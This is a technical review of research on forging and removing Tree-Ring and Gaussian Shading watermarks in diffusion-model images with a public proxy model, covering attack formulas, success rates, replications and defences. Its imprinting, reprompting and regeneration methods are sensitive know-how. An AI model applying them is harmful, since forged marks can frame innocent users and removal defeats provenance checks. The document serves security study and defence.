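# Black-box forgery and removal of semantic watermarks in diffusion-model images

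## How a watermark is hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise

A semantic watermark is a hidden mark that the provider of an AI image generator places in the random numbers from which the generator makes an image, rather than in the image's pixels. The provider can later estimate those numbers from the image and look for the mark. The mark can be used for detection (deciding whether an image came from the provider's model) and attribution (identifying the user who requested it). A provider might use detection to label an image as AI-generated, and attribution to find out who made a fake photograph that is spreading online.

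Both uses fail if outsiders can add or remove the watermark. A genuine photograph with a forged watermark looks AI-generated, and an innocent user may take the blame for it. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can forge or remove two such watermarks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, using one watermarked image and a public model different from the one that generated it. Follow-up work, including *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), still uses these two watermarks as test cases.

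### From noise to picture and back

Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading both work on latent diffusion models. Such a model contains an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a small array of numbers (a latent) and decodes latents into pictures. It also contains a neural network that removes noise from latents. In the Stable Diffusion models commonly used in this research, the latent of a 512 × 512 pixel picture has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values.

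Generation starts from the initial latent $z_T$, whose values the provider normally draws from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Guided by the user's text prompt $C$, the network then removes noise in a series of steps, often 50, to produce a clean latent $z_0$. The decoder turns $z_0$ into the picture.

A common procedure for these steps is DDIM, named after *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). It is deterministic: the same initial latent, prompt and settings always give the same picture. It treats each latent along the way as a mixture of the clean latent, with weight $a_t$, and noise, with weight $b_t$, where $a_t^2+b_t^2=1$ and a fixed schedule sets both weights. At step $t$ the network looks at the current latent and the prompt and produces an estimate $e_t$ of the noise. The procedure uses that estimate to guess the clean latent:

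$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-b_t\,e_t}{a_t}$$

It then puts back a slightly smaller amount of the same noise:

$$z_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\,\hat z_0+b_{t-1}\,e_t$$

The weight $a_t$ is close to 1 when the latent is nearly clean and close to 0 when it is nearly all noise. Papers usually state the schedule as $\bar\alpha_t=a_t^2$ and so write $a_t$ as $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, as Lee and colleagues do. Müller and colleagues omit this square root in the denominator of the first formula, which is evidently a misprint.

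Inversion runs the process the other way. The provider encodes a finished picture into $z_0$ and adds the estimated noise back step by step:

$$z_{t+1}=a_{t+1}\,\hat z_0+b_{t+1}\,e_t$$

Standard inversion only approximates the original path. Exactly undoing the step from $z_{t+1}$ to $z_t$ requires the network's noise estimate at $z_{t+1}$, the unknown latent. As *TINA+* (2026) explains, standard inversion uses the estimate at $z_t$ instead. This substitution adds little error when neighbouring steps are similar, so taking more, smaller steps helps. The autoencoder adds further error because encoding a decoded image does not return exactly the same latent. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) claims that no current method accurately recovers the latents from a finished image.

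The provider usually does not know the prompt either, because people share pictures without it, so inversion runs with an empty prompt. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that the recovered noise still stays close enough to the original to detect the watermark. Detection tolerates considerable error because it needs only a coarse pattern in the latent, not the exact values.

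### Tree-Ring

Wen and colleagues write their pattern into the Fourier transform of the initial latent, that is, into its description as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They choose a disc $M$ around the lowest frequencies, with a radius of 10 in their main experiments, and overwrite the values inside it with a secret key $k^*$. The rest stays random:

$$\mathcal F(z_T)_i=\begin{cases}k^*_i & i\in M\\ \text{Gaussian noise} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

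Transforming back gives an array that still looks like noise, and generation proceeds as usual.

In the version that gives the method its name, the key consists of concentric rings, each with a single value drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Rotating an image also rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves the rings looking the same. This property largely survives the diffusion process. After a 75-degree rotation, the ring key scored 0.935 on a measure where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, while a key of unstructured random values scored 0.486.

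To check a picture, the provider inverts it, takes the Fourier transform $y$ of the recovered latent and measures how far $y$ lies from the key:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k^*_i-y_i|^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}|y_i|^2$$

A picture without the watermark should invert to ordinary Gaussian noise. In that case $\eta$ follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussian variables whose means are not zero. It has $|M|$ degrees of freedom and noncentrality $\lambda=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k^*_i|^2$. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would bring $y$ at least this close to the key:

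$$p=\Pr\left(\chi^2_{|M|,\lambda}\le\eta\right)$$

The provider accepts the picture as watermarked when $p$ falls below a threshold.

If the theory held exactly, a threshold of 0.01 would wrongly accept 1% of ordinary images. Müller and colleagues instead set the thresholds from tests on 5,000 watermarked and 5,000 clean images generated with each target model, according to the *Supplementary Material for Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*. For a 1% false-positive rate, the thresholds were between 0.016 and 0.026, so the formula is somewhat too cautious at that level. For a 0.1% rate, they ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0056, so the formula is too lenient for some models. Even a true 1% rate is high for practical use, because a platform that checked a million ordinary photographs would wrongly flag about ten thousand.

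Tree-Ring detects only whether the mark is present. Wen and colleagues left open whether each user could have a separate key. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), citing later work on the scheme, reports that a detector can tell only a small number of keys apart, so attributing an image to a particular user needed a different design.

### Gaussian Shading

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) hides a string of bits, which can serve as a user's identity number. In the standard setting, the message has 256 bits. The provider repeats it 64 times to get 16,384 bits, one for each value of the 4 × 64 × 64 latent.

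The provider then encrypts the repeated message with a stream cipher, ChaCha20. A stream cipher stretches a secret key into a long sequence of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines it with the message by flipping each message bit wherever the keystream has a 1. The output looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the key. Each encrypted bit $m_i$ now decides the sign of one latent value: 0 means negative and 1 means positive. The size of the value remains random. In formula, with $u$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution,

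$$z_{T,i}=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+m_i}{2}\right)$$

The encrypted bits are 0 or 1 equally often, so the latent as a whole follows the same Gaussian distribution as an unmarked one. Tree-Ring, by contrast, changes the distribution slightly.

To read the message, the provider inverts the picture, notes the sign of each recovered value, decrypts the 16,384 signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each message bit. After decryption, a wrong sign still corrupts only one copy of one bit. Yang and colleagues varied the number of copies and found that it greatly affects how accurately the message is read. The table gives the share of message bits read correctly, for untouched pictures and on average over nine kinds of distortion such as compression, blur and cropping.

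| Message length | Copies of each bit | Untouched | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bits | 4 | 94.1% | 73.0% |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| 256 bits | 64 | 99.99% | 97.2% |
| 64 bits | 256 | 100% | 99.6% |

With 256 bits, accuracy on untouched pictures stayed above 99.9% even when the prompt had steered generation strongly and inversion used an empty prompt.

How many matching bits should count as a match? A picture without the watermark decrypts to random bits, each of which agrees with a given user's message half the time. The expected score is therefore 128 of 256, and the chance of scoring more than $\tau$ is

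$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{256}\binom{256}{i}$$

For a single message and a false-positive rate of one in a million, the threshold is 166 bits. But a provider who wants attribution compares the recovered message with every user's identity number, and each comparison is another chance of an accidental match. With $N$ users the rate becomes

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau,N)=1-\bigl(1-\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)\bigr)^N\approx N\cdot\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)$$

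With 100,000 users, keeping the overall rate at one in a million requires a rate of about one in a hundred billion per comparison. This raises the threshold to 181 of 256 bits, or 0.70703, which an image must exceed. Müller and colleagues used this stricter threshold throughout, for both detection and attribution.

Yang and colleagues checked the formula on 50,000 ordinary photographs, and the measured rates followed it closely. That sample is too small to observe one-in-a-million events reliably, so the rates for such rare events rely on the formula.

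### Why each image needs a fresh nonce

Besides the key, ChaCha20 takes a nonce, a number that need not be secret but should be used only once. The original paper did not specify how providers should manage keys and nonces, which caused problems. If a provider uses the same key and nonce for all of a user's pictures, the keystream stays the same, so the encrypted message does too, and all those pictures start from the same pattern of signs.

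*Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows that reusing a nonce makes the generated pictures more alike. A measure of the average difference between pictures fell from 0.63 without a watermark to 0.55 with reuse, but stayed at 0.63 with fresh nonces. Reuse also makes the watermark detectable. An attacker who holds one earlier picture can invert it and a new one, compare the signs, and tell almost every time whether the new one carries the same mark. The original proof of undetectability did not rule this out because it covered only a user who generates a single picture. The paper extends the proof to many pictures, provided the nonce never repeats.

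Reusing the same key and nonce also distorted the evidence on attacks. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), Yang, Ci and colleagues, a different group from the inventors of Gaussian Shading, averaged many watermarked pictures, subtracted an average of clean ones, and treated the remainder as the watermark. Subtracting this remainder from Gaussian Shading pictures cut bit accuracy to 0.56, barely better than chance. The *Supplementary Material* attributes this result to a fixed key and nonce. When each picture has a new key and nonce, averaging finds no common pattern. Müller and colleagues used new ones for each picture in all their experiments, and when they repeated the attack with 5,000 pictures, the provider's check still recognised every Gaussian Shading watermark. The inventors' published code also draws a new key and nonce for each picture.

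Fresh nonces, though, require the provider to store one for every picture it has made and try them all on each image it checks. Each nonce tried yields a new random string and so another chance of an accidental match, which the user-count formula leaves out. At a threshold of 181 bits, a provider that had made a billion pictures would wrongly accept about one ordinary image in two hundred, even if it compared each decryption only with the user who had requested that picture. It would need a higher threshold. Later schemes avoid the search by carrying the missing information in the picture itself, as *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) does with a 32-bit seed.

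### The secrecy assumption

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the message but not from copying it. Anyone who recovers the signs of a watermarked picture's initial latent can start a new picture from the same signs, without having the key or knowing what the signs encode. The provider will then decrypt them to the original user's identity.

Yang and colleagues considered an attacker who has the provider's own model, inverts a user's harmless picture to recover its latent, and then generates a harmful picture from that latent with a different prompt. The provider's check then traces the harmful picture to the innocent user. They concluded that operators must keep the model from leaking. Wen and colleagues also counted it as an advantage that only the model's owner can invert a picture, because an attacker then cannot even test whether tampering has worked. But newsrooms and social media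 platforms then cannot check a picture without the provider's help.

Both schemes thus depend on the assumption that someone without the target model cannot estimate the initial latent well enough to read or copy the pattern. There is some reason to believe this, because inversion starts from the target model's encoder and uses its network at every step, so a different model should produce a different latent.

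But even a poor copy can be enough. With each bit repeated 64 times and a threshold of 181, a forger whose errors were independent would need to get only about 54% of the signs right, compared with 50% from blind guessing. The same tolerance for errors that lets a watermark survive compression and blur also helps the forger. Müller and colleagues tested whether an unrelated public model can reach that accuracy.

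## The original experiments: forging and removing watermarks with an unrelated model

In the experiments of Müller and colleagues, the attacker has one watermarked picture, perhaps one that a user posted online, and a public diffusion model. The attacker does not have the provider's model, the watermark key, the user's message or the prompt behind the picture. Earlier forgery methods needed more than this. In one attack on Tree-Ring, for example, the attacker has to ask the provider for a picture of white noise, which the attacker blends into a photograph. This fails when the watermark identifies users, because the forgery points back to the attacker's account.

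Both new attacks begin by estimating an initial latent for the reference image. The attacker encodes the image with the proxy model's autoencoder and inverts it with the proxy's network. The result, $\tilde z_T^{(w)}$, is the initial latent from which the proxy would have made the image, although a different model made it.

### Imprinting

Imprinting puts the watermark on a picture that already exists, such as a news photograph. The attacker encodes this cover image into a latent $z_0^{(c)}$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the cover image invert to nearly the same initial latent as the reference image. Writing $I$ for the proxy's whole inversion, the attacker minimises

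$$L_{\text{forge}}(\delta)=\left\|\,I\!\left(z_0^{(c)}+\delta\right)-\tilde z_T^{(w)}\right\|^2$$

by gradient descent, which repeatedly works out how each value of $\delta$ affects the distance and adjusts it to make the distance smaller. The proxy's decoder then turns the altered latent back into a picture. Nothing in the formula penalises visible changes. The picture stays recognisable because the search starts from the cover image and stops after a limited number of steps, so a stronger forgery generally costs more damage.

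Small faces and lettering degrade most. Just encoding and decoding a real photograph with a common autoencoder distorts them noticeably. Müller and colleagues therefore added an optional mask $m$, which is 1 over the parts to protect and 0 elsewhere. After each step they replace $\delta$ with $\delta\,(1-m)$, which leaves the protected parts of the latent unchanged. At the end they paste the original pixels back over those parts, so the rest of the picture has to carry the watermark.

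For removal, the attacker starts from the watermarked picture's own latent $z_0^{(w)}$ and changes one sign in the formula:

$$L_{\text{remove}}(\delta)=\left\|\,I\!\left(z_0^{(w)}+\delta\right)+\tilde z_T^{(w)}\right\|^2$$

This distance is smallest when the picture inverts to $-\tilde z_T^{(w)}$, the original initial latent with every sign reversed.

### Reprompting

Reprompting makes a new picture instead of altering an existing one. The attacker gives the proxy model $\tilde z_T^{(w)}$ as its initial latent, along with any prompt, and generates a picture as usual. If enough of the pattern survives both the inversion and the new generation, the provider's check will accept the picture. Yang and colleagues had feared this attack from someone with the provider's own model, but here the attacker uses a different model.

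In a stronger variant, the attacker tries several prompts. Against Gaussian Shading, the attacker can also redraw the size of every latent value while keeping its sign. Each redraw gives the proxy a new starting point with the same recovered message.

### The tests

The proxy was Stable Diffusion 2.1 in all the main experiments. Müller and colleagues chose four targets at increasing distance from it:

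- SD2.1-Anime is their own fine-tune of the proxy, trained further on 10,000 captioned anime pictures. It stands for a provider that adapts a public model and considers the result private enough.
- SDXL is a later and larger model of the Stable Diffusion family.
- PixArt-Σ uses a transformer, a different type of neural network, to remove noise.
- FLUX.1 also uses a transformer, and its latents have 16 channels (layers of values) where the other models have 4.

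All images were 512 × 512 pixels. For imprinting, the team paired 100 watermarked images from each target with 100 everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. For removal, they used 100 watermarked images per target. They tested basic reprompting on 1,000 images per target, with new prompts from a public dataset of prompts for inappropriate images. They tested the stronger variant on 100 images per target, making three attempts per image against Tree-Ring and nine against Gaussian Shading, and counted a success if any attempt passed.

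The table shows the share of images that the provider's check accepted as watermarked. A higher share means more successful forgery, or less successful removal. The imprinting and removal figures are for 150 steps.

| Attack | Watermark | SD2.1-Anime | SDXL | PixArt-Σ | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery by imprinting | Gaussian Shading | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| | Tree-Ring | 100% | 99% | 84% | 28% |
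| Forgery by reprompting, one attempt | Gaussian Shading | 98.3% | 99.5% | 93.4% | 65.6% |
| | Tree-Ring | 89.6% | 96.8% | 87.5% | 12.8% |
| Forgery by reprompting, best of several | Gaussian Shading (9) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| | Tree-Ring (3) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 35% |
| Removal by imprinting | Gaussian Shading | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Tree-Ring | 3% | 12% | 14% | 0% |

The Gaussian Shading threshold allows one false acceptance in a million, whereas the Tree-Ring threshold allows one in a hundred. Despite this stricter check, Gaussian Shading was easier to forge on nearly every target. Every forgery that passed the Gaussian Shading check was also attributed to the intended victim among 100,000 simulated users. This is because, as the *Supplementary Material* explains, once a message passes the threshold, another user's random number is very unlikely to match it better.

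Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 is the one clear case of resistance. Müller and colleagues attribute this to FLUX.1 having a different architecture and autoencoder from the proxy, and to the watermark being weaker there, because Tree-Ring writes its rings into only one channel, out of 16 in FLUX.1 and 4 in the other models. Gaussian Shading fills all the channels. To fit it to the larger latent, the team kept the 256-bit message and repeated each bit 256 times instead of 64. The extra repetition also helps the forger, because if errors were independent, about 52% of the signs would have to be right, compared with about 54% for the other models. A 512-bit message with each bit repeated 128 times would also have needed about 52%, so keeping the message at 256 bits probably did not decide the result.

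More steps helped most against the distant targets. On FLUX.1, 66% of imprinted Gaussian Shading forgeries passed after 50 steps, 88% after 100 and 95% after 150. On SD2.1-Anime and SDXL, all of them had passed by step 50.

The "best of several" figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success. An attacker who cannot run the provider's check does not know which of nine images passed, but could still publish all nine. Failures also seem to cluster. If each attempt on FLUX.1 succeeded independently 65.6% of the time, nine attempts would almost never all fail, but they did for 12 of 100 reference images. The inversion probably recovered too few signs for those images, and every later attempt inherited the errors.

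### Cost and visible damage

An imprinting attack of 150 steps took 25 to 40 minutes on one NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card. Most of that time went into calculating gradients through the whole inversion. Reprompting took 30 seconds to two minutes, including generating the watermarked reference image and running the provider's check.

Imprinting changes a picture mainly along its edges. In the examples in the *Supplementary Material*, small text and small faces change noticeably, while the outlines of dark objects against bright backgrounds look almost the same as before. Removal does similar damage. Reprompting generates a new picture, so it has no original to preserve. The supplement also gives peak signal-to-noise ratios, which measure how much pixel values differ from the original, of around 30 decibels. Müller and colleagues later corrected these figures, so they are not a reliable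 guide to the damage.

### Comparison with other ways of removing the watermark

A simpler attack, adversarial embedding, also needs only one picture and a public autoencoder. It moves the picture's latent away from its starting point while limiting the change to each pixel to 8 levels out of 255. It does not try to affect the initial latent, where the watermark lies. Gaussian Shading detection stayed at 100% on all four targets. Tree-Ring detection stayed between 93% and 99% on three targets and fell to about two-thirds on FLUX.1. Inverting all the way to the initial latent evidently makes removal much more effective.

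Averaging many watermarked pictures works on Tree-Ring because every picture contains the same key. On FLUX.1, subtracting the average pattern from 10 pictures reduced detection to 36%, and using 5,000 reduced it to 11%. Imprinting reduced detection to 0% with one picture. It also removed every Gaussian Shading watermark, which averaging cannot do when keys and nonces are fresh.

However, the 0% detection rate for Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 is weaker evidence for imprinting than it looks. Detection collapsed almost as soon as the attack began, which Müller and colleagues attribute to the difference between the two autoencoders. A cruder method, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, cut detection to 13% on the same target. The Tree-Ring signal in FLUX.1 seems so fragile that many kinds of processing destroy it. The results on SDXL and PixArt-Σ are more informative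 about the attack itself. After 50 steps, the Tree-Ring watermark was still detected in 64% and 75% of pictures, respectively, and these rates fell to 12% and 14% only by step 150.

### Removal leaves a reversed watermark

On SD2.1-Anime, the removal attack lowered Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy to 0.02, or about 5 matching bits out of 256, whereas successful removal should bring it down to 0.5, the level of chance.

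This happens because the target in the removal formula is the original latent with every sign reversed. When most signs flip, nearly every majority vote comes out wrong, and the image then contains the user's message with the ones and zeros swapped. Chance would practically never produce so few matches, so a provider could detect the tampering by also checking for scores that are too low. With the threshold that Müller and colleagues used, the symmetric cutoff is 74 matching bits or fewer, and adding this second test would only double the false-positive rate. The same idea should work for Tree-Ring in principle, because reversing a latent's signs also reverses the signs of its Fourier transform. The provider would look for $-k^*$ as well as $k^*$.

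This is an inference from the formula and the reported accuracy. An attacker could respond by stopping earlier, when the score is near one half, but the right moment differs between targets. On PixArt-Σ, the check still recognised 18% of Gaussian Shading pictures after 50 steps, and an attacker who cannot run the check cannot directly tell how far the score has fallen.

### Why a different model recovers the pattern

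Under the secrecy assumption behind both watermarks, a different model should recover a useless latent. To measure how far this assumption fails, Müller and colleagues ran basic reprompting on all 49 target-proxy pairings of seven models, including each model paired with itself, using 100 images per pairing. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL, PixArt-Σ, the community fine-tune Waifu Diffusion, and two models trained separately on other data, Common Canvas and Mitsua Diffusion One. The experiment did not include FLUX.1.

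For Gaussian Shading, bit accuracy exceeded the threshold of 0.707 in every pairing. The lowest value was 0.828, with PixArt-Σ as proxy and Waifu Diffusion as target. Pairings within the Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 family, including Waifu Diffusion, scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Tree-Ring results varied more between pairings. The p-values were around 0.001 or lower within that family, but between 0.047 and 0.096 with PixArt-Σ as proxy against the same models, which is too high to pass a check at a 1% false-positive rate. The choice of proxy therefore matters, although an attacker can download several.

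The most obvious explanation for the pattern of success is the autoencoder. Two models whose autoencoders compress a picture in the same way start their inversions from the same latent. The team encoded 100 photographs with each model's autoencoder and compared the latents. They were very similar among Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, Waifu Diffusion and Common Canvas, and also between SDXL and PixArt-Σ. These groupings roughly match the pattern of success.

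The evidence from Common Canvas is weaker than it appears because the model is only partly independent of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its noise-removing network is independent, but its autoencoder matches that of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in every weight to a precision of one in a thousand. The high transfer between the two models shows that training the noise-removing network on different data gives little protection, but it is not evidence about models with unrelated autoencoders.

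Mitsua is a better test because its autoencoder, also trained from scratch, produces latents that differ clearly from the others. Yet with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as proxy and Mitsua as target, bit accuracy was 0.960 and the Tree-Ring p-value was 0.0014. Similar autoencoders help the attacker, but something else must also help the watermark pattern transfer between models, and the experiments do not identify it. Lee and colleagues later derived a theoretical minimum for the distortion that a mismatch between models imposes on any forgery.

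Fine-tuning does not make the target and proxy models different enough to stop the attack. Training SD2.1-Anime for longer made the attack less effective, but the decline levelled off after about 4,000 training steps, and forgeries still crossed most of the detection thresholds. This training changed only the noise-removing network, so the target and proxy still shared an autoencoder.

The attacker also doesn't need to know which sampler (the procedure for the denoising steps) the provider used to generate the reference image. In a smaller test with 30 attacks on SDXL, reference images made with DDIM and with an alternative called DPM worked almost equally well. Forgeries scored lower when the provider used DPM for its own check, but so did genuine pictures. The average p-value of untouched Tree-Ring pictures rose from about $10^{-21}$ with DDIM to about $2\times10^{-7}$ with DPM. A provider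 that switched to DPM for its check would have to loosen its threshold to keep recognising edited pictures, and forgeries would then pass again.

### Why a stricter threshold does not help

A forged watermark usually matches the expected watermark less closely than a genuine one does, so a provider might try to tell them apart by requiring a closer match. Müller and colleagues tested this on SD2.1-Anime and PixArt-Σ. They generated 1,000 genuine watermarked images with each model, applied ordinary edits to them and compared their scores with those of the forgeries. The edits were JPEG compression, two kinds of noise, a brightness change, a 3-degree rotation and a crop to 90% followed by rescaling.

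The scores of forgeries and genuine pictures overlapped. Under both watermarks, genuine pictures with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) scored about as badly as forgeries, so any threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would reject those pictures too. Few pictures online have that kind of noise, but cropping and resizing are common, and the *Supplementary Material* reports that cropping with rescaling disturbs both watermarks considerably. Some forgeries scored as well as unedited genuine pictures. A provider could instead change the watermark itself, as *SemBind* later did by tying the hidden pattern to the picture's content.

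### The choice of targets

Every target in these experiments was either a publicly downloadable model or the team's own fine-tune of one. The researchers could not test a company's private model because they had to run the provider's side of the system themselves to measure success. The results on SD2.1-Anime apply fairly directly to providers that build on public models. A company that trained its own autoencoder and never released it might be better protected. The closest substitutes for that case here are Mitsua and FLUX.1, and their results differ. Both watermarks transferred easily to Mitsua, while on FLUX.1 imprinting forged Gaussian Shading in 95% of cases and Tree-Ring in 28%.

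## Later tests: replication, cheaper attacks, theory and defences

### Replication

Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026), in *Forging Tree-Ring*, repeated the reprompting attack on Tree-Ring as a course project at Northern University Bangladesh. They ran it on two graphics cards provided free by an online notebook service. As in the original tests, SDXL was the target and Stable Diffusion 2.1 the proxy. The provider's check accepted five of six forgeries, all six genuine watermarked pictures and none of six clean ones. Each attack took about five and a half minutes.

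Six forgeries are too few to estimate how often the attack works. Five succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. That range includes the original rate of 96.8%, but also the rates of much weaker attacks. All the pictures shared one Tree-Ring key, and the group tested only unedited pictures. They also ran Müller and colleagues' released code, so any error in it would also affect their results. The failed forgery's distance from the key was within the range of the clean pictures, so it was not close to succeeding.

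Two groups repeated the attacks on a larger scale to test their defences. Lee and colleagues imprinted watermarks on 100 photographs per target, again with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. After 100 steps, 88% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries passed on FLUX.1, the same share as in the original experiment. They also tested Stable Diffusion 3, which, like FLUX.1, has a transformer and 16-channel latents. On that model, 94% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries and 63% of the Tree-Ring forgeries passed, compared with 14% of the Tree-Ring forgeries on FLUX.1. The Tree-Ring threshold in this experiment allowed only one false acceptance in a thousand. Tree-Ring's resistance on FLUX.1 therefore does not extend to every model of that type. For three later watermarks that also write into the Fourier transform, at most 4% of forgeries passed on either 16-channel model.

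*SemBind* measured how much imprinting damages a photograph. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 23 decibels after 50 steps and 21 after 150. At 21 decibels, a typical pixel is off by more than 20 of 255 brightness levels, which is easy to see.

### Faster forgery

Imprinting is slow, and reprompting cannot put a watermark on an existing photograph. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Plug-and-Plant, an attack that avoids both problems. The attacker inverts the reference image once with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and uses the recovered latent as the starting noise for a regenerative model, a diffusion model that redraws an existing picture to sharpen it or restore a face. The cover image guides the redrawing, so the result resembles the cover but is generated from the watermarked noise. This took 4 to 29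 seconds per picture, while 50 steps of imprinting took almost 20 minutes on the same kind of graphics card.

On SDXL, at least 99% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries passed with every regenerative model tested. On PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1, the pass rate ranged from 61% to 100%. Zhu and colleagues obtained these rates with an easier check than the original, accepting an image when about 60% of its bits matched, whereas Müller and colleagues required more than 70.7%. On PixArt-Σ, forgeries made with sharpening and restoration models matched only 61% to 71% of bits on average, so many of them would probably fail the stricter check. Tree-Ring again resisted the attack on FLUX.1, with no version succeeding more than 13% of the time.

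Whether the forgeries look better than imprinted ones depends on the measure. Most versions scored far higher than imprinting on measures that judge a picture without comparing it to an original, but every version had a lower signal-to-noise ratio on both sets of real photographs. The regenerative models produce sharp pictures by adding plausible detail that isn't in the original, which is a drawback for someone who wants to discredit a particular news photograph. The most reliable model for forgery, which was built to remove watermarks, produced images that differed most from the originals and looked about as poor as imprinted ones.

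Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, do without the noise-removing network altogether. Their attacker needs only a public autoencoder, whose encoder is $E$ below, and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels of the cover image $x^{(c)}$ that minimises

$$\left\|E\!\left(x^{(c)}+\delta\right)-E\!\left(x^{(w)}\right)\right\|+\lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

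Here $x^{(w)}$ is the reference image, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the change smaller. The result still looks like the cover to a person, but the encoder maps it close to the reference image. The provider's inversion starts from that encoding, so it ends close to the watermarked initial latent.

The method relies on many different clean latents inverting to the same watermark. To support this, Jain and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images with one watermark and 1,000 without, and it separated them perfectly. The separation alone is weak evidence, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 2,000 points in 16,384 dimensions. Moving a latent across the boundary also added or removed the watermark, which is stronger evidence.

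Gaussian Shading forgeries succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, with signal-to-noise ratios between 28 and 34 decibels. Tree-Ring forgeries succeeded 79% to 94% of the time, but the check was lenient, accepting any p-value below 0.05. The only targets were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The attacker used the autoencoder from version 1.4, which is the same as the first target's and probably closely related to the second's. It is still unknown how well the method would work against an unfamiliar autoencoder, such as that of FLUX.1.

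The same method can remove a watermark by pushing the picture's encoding towards that of a single-coloured image. It removed Tree-Ring from 94% to 99% of pictures but Gaussian Shading from only 11% to 70%. Jain and colleagues explain that Gaussian Shading puts a strong signal into the whole latent, so a forger needs to copy only part of it, while removal requires destroying nearly all of it. Imprinting removed Gaussian Shading every time in the original tests, so the lower rates reflect a limit of their method rather than a strength of the watermark.

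### A lower bound on the forger's error

In imprinting, reprompting and Plug-and-Plant, the attacker copies an estimate of the initial latent, obtained with a different model from the one that generated the image. Lee and colleagues asked how accurate such an estimate can be. They used rate-distortion theory, which studies how faithfully one can reconstruct a signal from limited information.

Given a watermarked picture, the target model implies one probability distribution over possible latents and the proxy implies another. Lee and colleagues measure the gap between the two by their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$, which is zero only if the distributions agree. Their bound on the attacker's mean squared error is

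$$D_{\min}(R)\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{irr}}+\sigma^2\,2^{-2(R-I_{\mathrm{pen}})},\qquad I_{\mathrm{pen}}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{D_{\mathrm{irr}}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$R$ is the amount of information the attacker has, in bits per latent value, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The second term is the standard result for a Gaussian signal, in which each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. The attacker loses $I_{\mathrm{pen}}$ of the $R$ bits to the mismatch. The first term does not depend on $R$, so no amount of information or computing power reduces the error to zero.

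The derivation assumes that both distributions are Gaussian with different means but the same variance. Lee and colleagues found that the errors of real forgeries look roughly Gaussian, and that the variances for SDXL and PixArt-Σ are within 23% of the variance for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The Gaussian check is weak because it used random weighted sums of many errors, which tend to look Gaussian whatever the individual errors are like. A larger weakness is that the proof adds $D_{\mathrm{irr}}$ to the bound as a modelling step and does not derive it from what an attacker could do. The theorem is therefore better read as a model of these attacks than as a guarantee against all of them.

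Even if the bound holds, it does not stop forgery, because the provider's check tolerates large errors. For Gaussian Shading on SDXL, the mean squared error was 0.43 when the target model inverted its own pictures and 1.24 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as proxy. Guessing zero for every value would give a lower error, 1, but would recover none of the signs, where Gaussian Shading stores its message. If the estimate has the same variance as the true latent and the two are jointly Gaussian, an error of 1.24 corresponds to a correlation of 0.38 and about 62% correct signs, while the threshold requires about 54%. Generating the forgery and inverting it again reduce accuracy, but the attacker can lose about 8 percentage points and still pass the check.

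### Detecting forgeries by their errors

Lee and colleagues also based a defence on the error. Before reading the watermark, the provider compares the latent recovered from a picture with the original watermarked latent. One measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two latents point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Another compares how neighbouring values vary together in small patches of the latent.

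The paper reports results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine picture scores as more genuine than a randomly chosen forgery. Guessing gives 0.5. When the attacker's proxy model differed from the target model, the cosine measure scored between 0.997 and 1.000 against reprompted forgeries of Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. The lowest score in this setting across all six watermarks tested was 0.911. When the attacker had the provider's own model, scores were between 0.92 and 0.98.

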